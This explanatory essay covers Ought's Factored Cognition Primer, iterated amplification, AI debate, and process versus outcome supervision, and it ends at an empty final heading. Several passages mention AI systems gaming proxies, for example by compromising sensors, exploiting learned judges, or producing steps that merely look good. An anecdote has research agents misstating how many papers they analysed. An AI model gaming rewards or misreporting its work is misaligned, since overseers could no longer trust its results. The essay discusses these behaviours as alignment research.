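# Ought's Factored Cognition Primer: writing language-model programs that split questions into subquestions

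## What is the Factored Cognition Primer, and why did Ought write it?

The *Factored Cognition Primer*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller, Justin Reppert and Luke Stebbing (2022), is a free online tutorial on programming with language models. Its readers write short Python programs that break a hard question into smaller ones, put each to a model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and assemble an answer from the replies. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing worked at Ought, a nonprofit research lab that wanted to make machine learning useful for careful deliberation. Ought announced the tutorial on 28 September 2022 in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, titled *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models*, and on its own website on 6 October. Ought released the tutorial alongside the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source Python library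 for running such programs and inspecting every step.

Ought said in the first line of its announcement that it wrote the primer to advance process supervision, which means checking or rewarding the individual steps of a model's reasoning. Outcome supervision means checking or rewarding only the final result. To supervise steps, people need steps that are small and clear enough to judge. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for breaking a complex reasoning task into many small, mostly independent tasks of that kind.

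### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought had been working on the idea for at least four years by then, at first with people in place of models. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, introduces the subject with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer. You can look up facts and do some calculations, but if the question is about supersymmetry and you have never studied physics, you will run out of time. Now suppose you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who each have 15 minutes to work but whose answers reach you at once. You could clearly do more. If every copy also had 100 assistants, and each of those had 100 more, and so on, the interesting question is which tasks, if any, would still be out of reach.

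Stuhlmüller described a working version of this in a talk to several AI research groups in April and May 2018. The basic unit is a workspace, where one person works on one question under a short time limit, such as 15 minutes. The person can keep notes on a scratchpad, reply to the question, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for somebody else, who sees the subquestion but not the thinking that led to it. The workspaces form a tree, and each person divides a budget among their subquestions, which limits how large the tree can grow. If a question is about something too long to copy out, such as a book, the person passes along a pointer that the next person can open.

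The isolation is deliberate. Nobody works on the problem long enough to build a private understanding of it, so everything that shapes the answer has to be written down somewhere in the tree. Stuhlmüller hoped that machines could learn to imitate the recorded steps. A bad result could then arise only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. He thought this fell far short of a guarantee but seemed a much better starting point than a system that people had judged only from outside.

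Some thinking can be split into smaller parts this way. Long multiplication splits into smaller multiplications and a sum, and a rough estimate of an unknown quantity splits into upper and lower bounds on its components. The scheme can in principle run any algorithm, so a failure would mean that people working in short bursts could not collectively come up with the right one. The hard cases in the talk were those where people normally learn over time. For example, a reader who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved dozens of easier ones and acquired concepts and intuitions along the way. Strangers working one after another for 15 minutes each would lack this background and have to write it all down explicitly, and Stuhlmüller said he was not sure how they would do it.

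He left two questions open: whether factored cognition can match a single person working over time on essentially all important tasks, and whether a large enough tree can go beyond that. In notes he later added to the talk, he defined factored cognition more strictly as this research question and said it is not an approach to alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) on its own. Even if every task split cleanly, researchers would still need a way to train trustworthy systems with the pieces. Ought had in mind researcher Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate the answers of a whole tree and then serves as the assistant in the next tree.

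### Process against outcomes

In April 2022, about half a year before the Primer, Ought restated its case as a choice between two ways of building AI. Builders of an outcome-based system measure how well the whole system performs and adjust all its parts to raise the score. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three networks looks like a model of the game world, but training tunes all three together for reward, so that network need not represent the world in a form a person could interpret. In a process-based system, people understand what each component is for and supervise it on that basis.

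Ought's working example was the literature review. Suppose you want to know whether iron supplements would help or harm you. You would first specify what kind of iron you mean, which benefits you care about, and what finding would settle the question. Then you would search for papers and check whether each study addresses your question, covers people like you, is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has a tolerable risk of bias. You would discard any study that fails any of these checks and combine the rest into an answer. If no studies remained, you would broaden the question and search again. You believe the conclusion because you believe the steps, and each step is small enough that a person can demonstrate it or evaluate someone else's attempt.

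Ought had two reasons for preferring this kind of system. First, some valuable tasks offer no outcome to learn from. Nobody training a system to forecast a vaccine's effects over several decades can wait for the results, and the same is true of most AI policy. If builders rely on outcomes alone, their systems will get good first at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people engaged with videos. The second reason is safety, because a system trained without an outcome measure has no such measure to game. An outcome measure is a proxy for what people want, and a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to raise the proxy by compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution than by doing the job.

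The second reason depends on people judging small steps better than finished answers, which needs to be tested. Somebody still has to approve or reject the steps, and a system could learn to produce steps that merely look good, just as it could with results. Ought was cautious here, writing that understanding the role of every component "may" avoid this failure.

Ought also conceded that end-to-end training, which tunes all parts of a system at once for a final score, will almost always win on any single metric, and that the parts soon lose their separate meanings once builders start using it. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which end-to-end systems later far outperformed. Ought expected most practical systems to mix process-based and outcome-based methods, and would have been content if the important ones were largely process-based. It also noted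 that every neural network is to some extent outcome-based on the inside. This applies to the Primer's programs too, which show the input and output of each call to GPT-3 but not what happens inside the model.

### Recipes, agents and traces

In the Primer, a recipe is a program that describes how to break down a task. The documentation for ICE, Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (2022), adds a condition taken directly from the 2018 workspaces, that if people handle each piece well on its own, they should end up with a good answer to the whole question. Agents carry out the steps by completing a text, scoring something or picking from a list of choices. An agent receives no information about which recipe called it and keeps nothing from one call to the next.

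The simplest recipe that calls a model has two functions. The first puts the user's question into a template: an instruction to answer, the question in quotation marks, and the word "Answer" followed by an opening quotation mark. The second passes this text to an agent with the line `recipe.agent().complete(prompt=prompt, stop='"')`. Because a language model continues the text it receives, GPT-3 writes an answer after the opening quotation mark, and the call ends when it produces the closing one. The default question is what is happening on 9 September 2022, which GPT-3 could not answer from its training data. A second version adds a background paragraph about a hackathon Ought was holding that day, and the model answers that a hackathon is happening.

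Running the recipe also produces a trace, ICE's record of the function calls, which opens in a web browser as a tree. The first version's tree has two nodes, one for the answering function and one for the call to the agent. Clicking a node shows its inputs and outputs and, for the agent call, the exact prompt. By default, ICE records the file's asynchronous functions, which can wait for a model's reply while other calls run, and skips ordinary functions on the assumption that they are quick and simple.

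The same recipe runs in several modes. In machine mode, the default, a model answers the questions, usually GPT-3. In human mode, the program asks the user at the command line. Augmented mode also asks the user, but offers the machine's answer as a default to accept or change. A programmer can use these modes to try out a decomposition by hand before running it with a model. However, Stuhlmüller and colleagues mention that agents in ICE carry no hidden state between calls, except for the human ones. A person who answers all the subquestions remembers the earlier ones, so a test by hand matches the strict isolation of the 2018 design only if different people answer different questions.

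The first recipe that divides up any work answers questions about a research paper. The sample paper is a trial that gave an antibiotic to young children in sub-Saharan Africa, and the sample question is what the study population was. The recipe first asks the model, in a separate parallel call for each paragraph, whether that paragraph answers the question, and records the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". The opening paragraph gets about 2.5 percent, and the highest of the printed values is about 47 percent. The program then passes the three best paragraphs as background text to the question-answering recipe from the earlier chapter. The printed answer is that the population was children aged 1 to 59 months "who weighed at least 38", which breaks off mid-number. Splitting the work this way lets a reader check separately whether the program picked the right paragraphs and whether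 the answer follows from them.

Other chapters cover a debate between two agents, recursive subquestions (which the Primer calls amplification), verifiers that estimate whether an answer or a step is correct, web search, a Python interpreter, step-by-step reasoning, and a recipe that lets the model choose among such methods. The book is unfinished. The chapter on choosing a sequence of actions "hasn't been written yet", and the last one, which was meant to combine everything with amplification, contains only an exercise.

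The Primer reports no accuracy figures, only sample runs chosen to illustrate its points. In one example, GPT-3 alone multiplies 578,921 by 12,312 and gets 7,223,849,252. When the recipe has GPT-3 write a Python expression and then runs it, the result is 7,127,675,352, which is correct. This shows why one might want to give the model a calculator, but not how often the recipe would fail on other questions. Ought left measurement to a companion paper that followed in 2023, on answering questions about scientific articles.

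### After the release

Ought was already using ICE in its work on Elicit, a research assistant that finds papers and extracts information from them. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that its board (Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt) had sold the lab's intellectual property to Elicit, by then an independent public benefit corporation. It also said that most of its staff had moved there. Elicit had raised $9 million and had more than 200,000 researchers using it each month. Ought kept an equity stake. It expected to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

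Development of the library slowed earlier than that. The piwheels package page *ought-ice* lists version 0.5.0, released on 22 February 2023, as the latest. The code remains public under a permissive licence, and the repository changed as late as April 2025, but the documentation still warned then that any part of the interface might change without notice.

Elicit kept the idea in another form. In June 2026 Stuhlmüller and his co-founder Jungwon Byun gave an interview for *Radically Better Reasoning*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Stuhlmüller described asking several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicology of a type of cancer drug. When he then asked how many they had analysed, they replied that it was not 100. To address this, Elicit's research agent writes a program in a small programming language, for instance to screen all the papers and then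 extract data from each, and the software runs the program as written. Such a program is close to a recipe, except that a model now writes it. Stuhlmüller still considered it an open question how much of the solution is checking the process and how much is better checks on the output.

Byun was more critical of the trace. She said that going through a model's steps in order amounts to repeating the work, which is inefficient and does not scale. She preferred independent checks, such as testing whether the findings are logically consistent or how much they change when an input changes. She drew this lesson from building ICE but gave no figures to support it. Her criticism bears directly on the Primer's purpose, because people can't supervise steps they have no time to read, however clearly the software displays them.

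## How does a Primer program split a question, and how much of iterated amplification is that?

The Primer's chapter on amplification comes closest to the tree of workspaces in the 2018 talk. Amplification means letting an agent call copies of itself to answer subquestions before it answers the main question. Christiano's iterated amplification adds a training step, distillation, in which a model learns to give the amplified system's answers directly. The Primer's programs use amplification but don't train any models.

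### Asking, answering and combining

The recipe first asks GPT-3 to break a question into two to five subquestions that someone who has never seen the original could answer. It treats each line of the reply as one subquestion and does not check how many there are. It then sends each subquestion to GPT-3 in a separate call. The calls run in parallel, and their prompts don't include the original question or the other subquestions. Finally, the recipe puts the subquestions and their answers into a new prompt as background, and GPT-3 answers the original question using this background "where helpful".

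The core of the program by Stuhlmüller and colleagues is short. Condensed into one function, with simpler names, it works like this:

```python
async def amplify(question, depth):
    background = []
    if depth > 0:
        parts = await ask_subquestions(question)
        replies = await map_async(parts, lambda part: amplify(part, depth - 1))
        background = list(zip(parts, replies))
    return await ask_model(question, background)
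```

Here `ask_model` stands for writing the prompt and sending it to GPT-3. To answer a question, the function first calls itself on each subquestion at a depth one lower, and `map_async` starts all of these calls at once. At depth 0, GPT-3 answers directly, without any background. Depth 1 gives one layer of subquestions, depth 2 gives the subquestions their own subquestions, and so on.

The user fixes the depth in advance, so the program splits every question above the bottom layer whether or not it needs splitting. In three exercises at the end of the chapter, the reader can change the program to pass the parent question down to the subquestions, ask subquestions one at a time so that early answers can shape later ones, or let the model decide when to stop splitting.

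### Creatine at three depths

The chapter's running example is the question of how creatine, a dietary supplement, affects cognition. At depth 0, GPT-3's answer is that creatine has improved cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. At depth 1, the answer is that the effect is mixed: some studies found better memory and reaction time, others found nothing significant, and the effect may vary between people. At depth 2, the answer is that the effect is inconclusive, with improvement in healthy adults in some studies and none in others, and that more research is needed.

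Splitting the question may not be why the deeper answers sound more careful. The five subquestions are what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what its benefits for cognition are, and what its side effects on cognition are. The third restates the original question. GPT-3's printed answer to it, from a single call with no further subquestions, already includes "the evidence is mixed" and the same remark about memory and reaction time. The depth-1 answer repeats this almost word for word.

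This run therefore cannot show that splitting caused the better answer. GPT-3 may give the cautious answer on only some tries, or rewording the question may have been enough. A fair test would give the undivided question as many calls as the recipe uses, across many questions with known answers.

The subanswers also conflict. The one about benefits is an unqualified claim that creatine has improved cognition in healthy adults, which doesn't fit with the evidence being mixed. The final call's answer was "mixed", but the prompt contains no rule for resolving such conflicts. This recipe also looks nothing up, so all five subanswers come from what GPT-3 learned in training. Splitting a question can bring out information that the model would otherwise have left out, but it can't supply a study that wasn't in the training data.

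### What an extra layer costs

Suppose every split produces k subquestions, and let T(d) be the number of model calls at depth d. A direct answer takes one call, so T(0) = 1. At any greater depth the program makes one call to get the subquestions, runs the whole recipe k times at the next depth down, and makes one call to combine the results:

T(d) = 2 + k·T(d − 1)

The total number of calls grows roughly k-fold with each layer. The waiting time grows much more slowly, because the program answers the subquestions in parallel. Each layer adds only two calls to the longest chain, one to split and one to combine, so that chain has 2d + 1 calls.

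| Depth | Calls with 2 subquestions each | Calls with 5 subquestions each | Longest chain of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 37 | 5 |
| 3 | 22 | 187 | 7 |

With enough parallel calls, a user would wait about seven times as long for a depth-3 answer as for a direct one, but would pay for up to 187 calls. Anyone checking the whole trace would have to read up to 187 prompts and their replies one at a time, which illustrates Byun's complaint about traces.

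The Primer does not measure whether the extra layers pay off. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, did so for a later system of a related kind. Their system loads a long text into a Python session as a variable. The model then writes code that cuts the text up and calls the model again on the pieces. With GPT-5 at the top and the smaller GPT-5-mini below it, the scores (in percent) were:

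| Task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a list | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Labelling nearly all entries and adding up the labels | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Answering questions from 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Answering questions about a body of code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |

Depth 0 means something different here, because the model can already use code to search and split the text and only lacks the ability to call itself. Recursion helped most when the answer depended on almost every pair of entries, and very little when a few documents contained the answer. The tests were small, with 20 questions in the pairs task and 50 in the labelling task, so the last increase, from 56.5 to 58.0, equals less than one question. A different model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, scored 66 on code when it couldn't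 call itself and 56 when it could.

Depth is also only a maximum in this system, and the model determines how much of it to use. On the pairs task, the average cost fell from $0.69 at depth 0 to $0.39 at depth 3. The Primer's closing chapter, "Amplification Revisited", is an exercise in giving the model similar choices. The reader is asked to write a generalised recipe in which the model can generate subquestions in sequence, search the web, run Python, write out its reasoning or check an answer.

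Zhang and colleagues' results are the best evidence here that recursion can help, but they concern texts too long or too dense for one model call, whereas the creatine question fits on one line.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's scheme is meant for training a model on tasks where no person can show it good answers or judge the ones it gives. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a transit system. In the scheme, a human expert, H, answers a question with help from several copies of the model in training, X. The expert asks X a subquestion, gets an answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer to the original question. The expert and the copies together form Amplify^H(X), and X then learns to imitate its answers.

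Four processes run side by side during training:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system records each subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. A second model, H', learns from these records to predict what H would ask and how H would combine the replies.
3. H' takes over H's role and answers many more questions with X's help, which saves human time and yields pairs of questions and answers.
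4. X learns from these pairs to give the answer when it has only the question.

At first X answers at random, and H, working without its help, can solve only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers, then helps H with slightly harder questions, learns the answers to these, and so on. Each round splits a question only once, because X answers the subquestions directly, and the depth builds up over training. Ought explained in its 2018 talk that after n rounds of amplification alone, the tree has on the order of 2^n agents, whereas distilling after every round can keep each tree at about three. A Primer program has to run its tree again for every question, while a distilled model would need one call.

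Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 elements to an element of the same set, and the question is where a given element ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. To find the result of six applications, H asks where the element is after three, then asks where three more would take it. Correct answers come from outside the system only for single applications. The other problems were evaluating a variable at the end of a chain of assignments, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the shortest path in a network, and finding which tree in a forest a point belongs to.

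X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model that trained on the true answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. The ordinary model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task. These numbers compare only the expert's work, which is the scarce part when the expert is a person. H' and X generated a great many further training examples between them.

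In these experiments, a hand-written algorithm played H instead of a person, which was possible because every task has a known, exact way of splitting it. As Christiano and colleagues say, the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn their messier ways of doing so. Their argument that it would work requires only that a team do better than one copy alone, even if the team is inefficient. If ten copies under an expert's direction do 10 percent better than one, X can learn from them, and the next round starts with a better X. The Primer's recipe would be an easy way to test for such an improvement with a given model and kind of question, by comparing depth 1 with depth 0 over a large sample.

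### What the Primer leaves out

In the Primer, GPT-3 splits the question, answers the parts and combines the answers. This leaves out the person whose judgment is supposed to define a good answer in iterated amplification. A person could take part through ICE's human mode, but no model would be trained on their decisions. A deeper run may give a better answer to one question, but it doesn't change GPT-3, so it doesn't improve the answer to the next.

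In return, the Primer keeps its tree, so someone who doubts the creatine answer can open the trace and find the subanswer it came from. In iterated amplification, the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and X may end up solving the task in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than looking at the problem as a whole. In notes on its talk, Ought also conceded that the distilled network copies the tree's answers but not its reasoning steps. It couldn't copy the steps directly, because the full tree would be far too large to write out. Ought suggested using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internals, to verify that the distilled model behaves as its overseers demonstrated.

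Distillation is awkward for process supervision, which Ought argued for in 2022 on the grounds that people can look at the steps and judge them. With distillation, people approve the steps that generate training data, then rely on a model that need not take those steps. Keeping the last layer of the tree in use would help a little, because users would see one set of subquestions, but every subanswer would still come from a model whose working is hidden.

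More recent work suggests that the worry is realistic. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training on the same step-by-step computations. One model saw the whole computation so far, while the other saw only the current subproblem. On problems like those in training, the first model matched the second once it had enough data. On modestly longer computations, the first model's accuracy collapsed, while the second stayed accurate. In one experiment, the result of an inner step stayed visible and equalled the final answer throughout training, so a model that saw the whole computation could copy that result instead of working out the answer.

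Both models had correct steps to learn from. X in the 2018 scheme is trained only on questions and final answers, so its training restricts how it reaches those answers even less. The result also supports the Primer's practice of giving each subquestion its own model call, at least for anyone who wants to train on the traces.

A model can be trained for this kind of work and still use the tree. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recorded runs in which a much larger model managed the recursion. The small model's scores rose by a median of 28.3 percent across four tasks, and it still worked by calling itself on pieces of the text. In the 2018 scheme, this resembles training H' more than X, because the model learned to split up the work instead of answering directly. But it learned this from another model, and no person had judged whether that model's steps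 were good.

### A debate without a judge

The Primer treats debate in much the same way. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two agents each answer a question and then argue in short turns, until a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The agents learn by playing against each other to win. The paper's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. After training, users can skip the debate and take an agent's opening answer.

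In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It classified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest player had to commit to a false label at the start, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the games.

Debate also takes fewer model calls than a full tree, because it follows a single line of argument. The Primer's debate makes eight calls, compared with up to 187 for the recursive recipe at depth 3. But a single line of argument is good evidence only if the debaters focus on the point that decides the question. In the proposal, they learn to do this by being rewarded for winning.

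The Primer's recipe has no such reward, so neither agent gains anything by catching the other in a mistake. Two agents, Alice and Bob, debate whether to legalise all drugs. The program assigns Alice to argue in favour and Bob to argue against, whereas Irving and colleagues let agents choose their answers and even agree. Each prompt contains the debate so far and an instruction to win "using reason and evidence" in one or two sentences. After eight turns the program prints the transcript and stops. The Primer leaves adding a judge as an exercise for the reader.

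In the printed run, Alice wrongly claims that all drugs have been legal in Portugal since 2001, and adds that drug use among young people has declined there. Bob doesn't correct her. He answers that the number of addicts will rise even if drug use falls, and the debate moves on to the cost of treatment.

Drugs are not legal in Portugal. A law in force since July 2001 decriminalised using, buying and possessing drugs for personal consumption, up to about ten days' supply, according to the *Portugal Country Drug Report 2019* from the EU drugs agency, EMCDDA. People caught with less than that go before a local commission, which can impose penalties but mainly considers whether they need treatment. Traffickers still face up to 12 years in prison. The text of the law, on the website of the Portuguese medicines authority Infarmed, classes personal use as an administrative offence. The EMCDDA's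 survey figures don't clearly support Alice's second claim either. The share of 15- and 16-year-olds who had ever used cannabis rose in the 2003 survey and stayed fairly stable up to 2015.

The error matters because Alice uses a country that stopped prosecuting users as evidence for legalising the whole trade. Bob could have won the point with one sentence. We can't tell from a single run how often GPT-3 would miss such a chance, but misses are likely because the same model plays both sides. If it has a fact wrong as Alice, it probably has it wrong as Bob, and neither can look anything up. In the chapter on long texts, Stuhlmüller and colleagues suggest, again as an exercise, a debate in which both agents have the same research paper and can quote passages that they cannot fake.

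## What did Ought find when it used the method on research papers?

The Primer's paper-reading recipe answers from the three highest-scoring paragraphs, but the choice of three is arbitrary. Stuhlmüller and colleagues point out that three paragraphs sometimes leave space in the prompt unused and sometimes don't fit. As exercises, they suggest using as many paragraphs as fit or having the model compare paragraphs in pairs. The scores are also rough. When asked what population the antibiotic trial studied, the recipe gives the highest score to a paragraph about how many communities took part, which doesn't mention the children's ages.

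*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), the Primer's companion paper, tests programs of this kind on three question-answering tasks from Ought's work on Elicit. Ought tried to improve on simple programs for these tasks, including the one Elicit was then using.

### Finding the step that fails

The workflow is a loop:

1. Write the simplest program that splits the task, for example into finding a relevant paragraph and answering from it.
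2. Run the program on papers for which the right answers are known.
3. Score the results.
4. Open the traces of the wrong answers and find the step that failed.
5. Fix that step by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewriting its prompt, then start again from step 2.

For the two tasks on medical trials, Ought made its own answer key. Two paid workers wrote an answer to each question, and someone at Ought then settled the final version, usually after substantial changes.

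### The placebo case

The program had to identify whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. This information helps a reader judge the risk of bias, because participants who know they are getting the real treatment may respond differently. Ought chose the task partly because it looked fairly easy.

In Elicit's existing program, a small ranking model called monoT5 picked one paragraph, and text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, answered from it. The program classified 71 percent of the test trials correctly. In all 14 trials it got wrong, it missed a placebo. For ten, the ranking model found no sign of a placebo, and for the other four it found a mention but no full description. In a trial of vitamin C for sepsis, the ranking model picked a passage comparing deaths in the vitamin C and placebo groups instead of one describing the placebo as dextrose in water.

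The improved program had two branches. The arms branch copied how Ought's staff read such papers. It listed the trial's arms (the groups that get different treatments), described each one, and checked whether any looked like a placebo and whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The paragraph branch checked each paragraph for whether the trial used a placebo. It answered no if any paragraph indicated that there was no placebo, and otherwise answered yes if at least one paragraph indicated that there was one. The program then combined the two branches' answers. To describe the placebo, it ranked paragraphs by comparing them in pairs and answered from the best ones.

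| Method | Used a placebo? (48 trials) | What was it? (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit's existing program | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Improved program | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |

The traces showed that classification depended almost entirely on the paragraph branch. Whenever the arms branch found an apparent placebo, its next step concluded that participants might be able to tell the arms apart, so the branch answered "unclear". The paper's worked example is the same antibiotic trial that the Primer uses. The model correctly identifies the placebo arm and notes that the placebo came in an identical bottle, but then overrides this finding by concluding that participants could tell which arm they were in.

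A developer could not have learned this from a score of 98 percent, so the case is good evidence that traces help developers understand a program. It is also a reason to be careful about designing steps to resemble human reasoning, because the arms branch seems sensible but contributed almost nothing.

Reppert and colleagues then tested whether the task needed a language model. They wrote a rule that answers no if the paper contains words like "open-label", yes if it contains words like "placebo", and no otherwise. The rule classified 45 of the 48 trials correctly, compared with 47 for the improved program. Most of the improvement in classification therefore came from looking through the whole paper. The rule was poor at describing the placebo because it copied the first matching sentence.

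The improvement in description is more interesting but less certain. In 14 of its 15 failures, the old program had missed the placebo and so didn't attempt a description. The improved program got 13 descriptions right, compared with 6 when as much of the paper as possible was put in one prompt. With only 20 trials, this difference could still be chance (p = 0.06).

### Adherence and questions about language research

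The second task was to list the experiments in a paper, the arms of each experiment, and how well the participants in each arm kept to the treatment. Accuracy rose from 40 to 70 percent for experiments, from 55 to 86 percent for arms, and from 53 to 70 percent for adherence. On adherence, 51 of the original program's 64 errors were false negatives, in which it answered "not mentioned" when the paper gave the information. All 51 occurred because the program picked a paragraph that didn't contain the answer.

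To select better paragraphs, the new program measured the probability the model gave the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" after each paragraph, and kept the paragraphs where it was low. The program found 76 percent of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9 percent, but accuracy on adherence rose only to 61 percent. The remaining nine points came from adding examples of good expert answers to the final prompt, which isn't decomposition. Without those examples, re-checking the selected paragraphs together lowered accuracy to 54 percent, and so did adding context from earlier paragraphs to each one.

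The adherence scores also need a better point of comparison. The papers reported adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would score 59 percent, which is higher than the original program's score and only 11 points below the final program's.

The third task tested whether the same techniques worked in another field. It used 100 questions from QASPER, a dataset of questions and answers about natural language processing papers. Better selection raised accuracy from 38 to 55 percent, and adding examples raised it to 69 percent. The methods ranked in the same order as for adherence, which suggests they weren't tuned only to medical trials.

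### What the gains depended on

The model text-davinci-002 could handle at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments) across its prompt and answer, so a full research paper often wouldn't fit. Reppert and colleagues say their programs mostly helped the model make better use of long text, so the results are stronger evidence about finding the right passage than about splitting up a chain of reasoning.

In all three case studies, the supervisor was the developer, who always had the right answers. The developer could tell from the answer key which traces to open, and then only had to find out why the answer was wrong. Someone using Elicit to learn something new has no answer key and would have to notice a bad step from its content alone. The case studies measured how far a developer can improve a program, not how well a user can notice bad steps.

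The test scores may also be slightly too high. Ought says it held out the test sets, but it decided what to fix by analysing 14 errors for placebos and 64 for adherence, exactly as many as the original program made on those sets. If the team used the test-set errors to choose its fixes, the final programs had an advantage that they wouldn't have on new papers.

### The prediction about outcome training

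In early 2023, Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead of outcome-based training because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call. Unless somebody built scalable infrastructure for process supervision, they expected outcome-based training to eventually "crush" it on performance.

Much of this came true within two years for tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason by rewarding correct final answers. The first version, R1-Zero, wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. A simple rule checked mathematical answers, and test cases checked code. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but did not reward or penalise the content of the reasoning.

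The training method, GRPO, samples 16 responses to each question and compares them with one another. If a response earns reward r, its training signal is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Over the same period, its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

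DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which are trained to score individual reasoning steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why DeepSeek dropped them. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. When a model does the judging, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and retraining the judge adds work. This third problem also applies to learned judges of final answers, which Guo and colleagues avoided on reasoning tasks for the same reason. The first two are more serious for Ought, because its whole approach needs steps that somebody can identify and judge.

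R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained the final R1 model, it added a reward for staying in one language and found that this slightly lowered performance.

The prediction has held up less well outside mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up their method for these tasks remains an open problem. This agrees with Ought's argument that some valuable tasks have no outcome from which a model can learn. DeepSeek's results also don't show that decomposition has become useless, because a recipe can still call a model trained on outcomes.

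### Splitting up work for stronger models

GPT-5, the main model that Zhang and colleagues tested, can take in 272,000 tokens, about 66 times as many as text-davinci-002, but it still has trouble with long texts. One task was to label entries and add up the labels. The text was 131,000 tokens long and fitted easily into one call, but GPT-5 scored only 44 percent this way, 12 points less than with code and one layer of calls. Another task was to compare pairs of entries. The text was only 32,000 tokens long, but GPT-5 scored 0.1 with a single call and 43.9 with code alone. Ought's main finding, that splitting helps a model use long text, therefore still applied to a much stronger model, although most of the gain on the pairs task came from code.

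Zhang and colleagues also tried problems whose difficulty lies in long reasoning. LongCoT-Mini consists of problems made up of many parts that depend on one another. They ran GPT-5.2 in a single call, then with code and one layer of subcalls, and then with added hints on how to split each kind of problem. The scores (in percent) were:

| Method | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
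|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Code and subcalls | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Code and subcalls, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

When the model had to work out for itself how to split the problems, its scores in maths and computer science fell sharply. With the hints, both scores were higher than with a single call. This supports Ought's practice of having a person design the decomposition, at least for some kinds of problem. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from splitting, because there was no run with code but without subcalls. Code alone may explain some of the gain, since a short program can often solve chess and logic puzzles.

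Weaker models can lose accuracy with each extra layer. Qwen3-Coder's score on the labelling task fell from 48 percent with one layer to 26 percent with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results at greater depth to syntax errors in the code it writes, which also occur inside the subcalls.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated two of the experiments with other models and 20 questions per condition. On the labelling task, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 percent in a single call, 60 percent with one layer and 55 percent with two. The texts were at most half as long as in the original experiment, so Kimi K2 may not have needed help. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0 percent in a single call, 42.1 percent with one layer and 33.7 percent with two. The rise from 0 may overstate the improvement, because Wang notes that in an early run with a score of zero, the model had found the answers but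 failed to give them in the required format. On a simple search task, using two layers instead of a single call lowered DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy from 100 to 70 percent and raised the average time from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

### A million steps without an error

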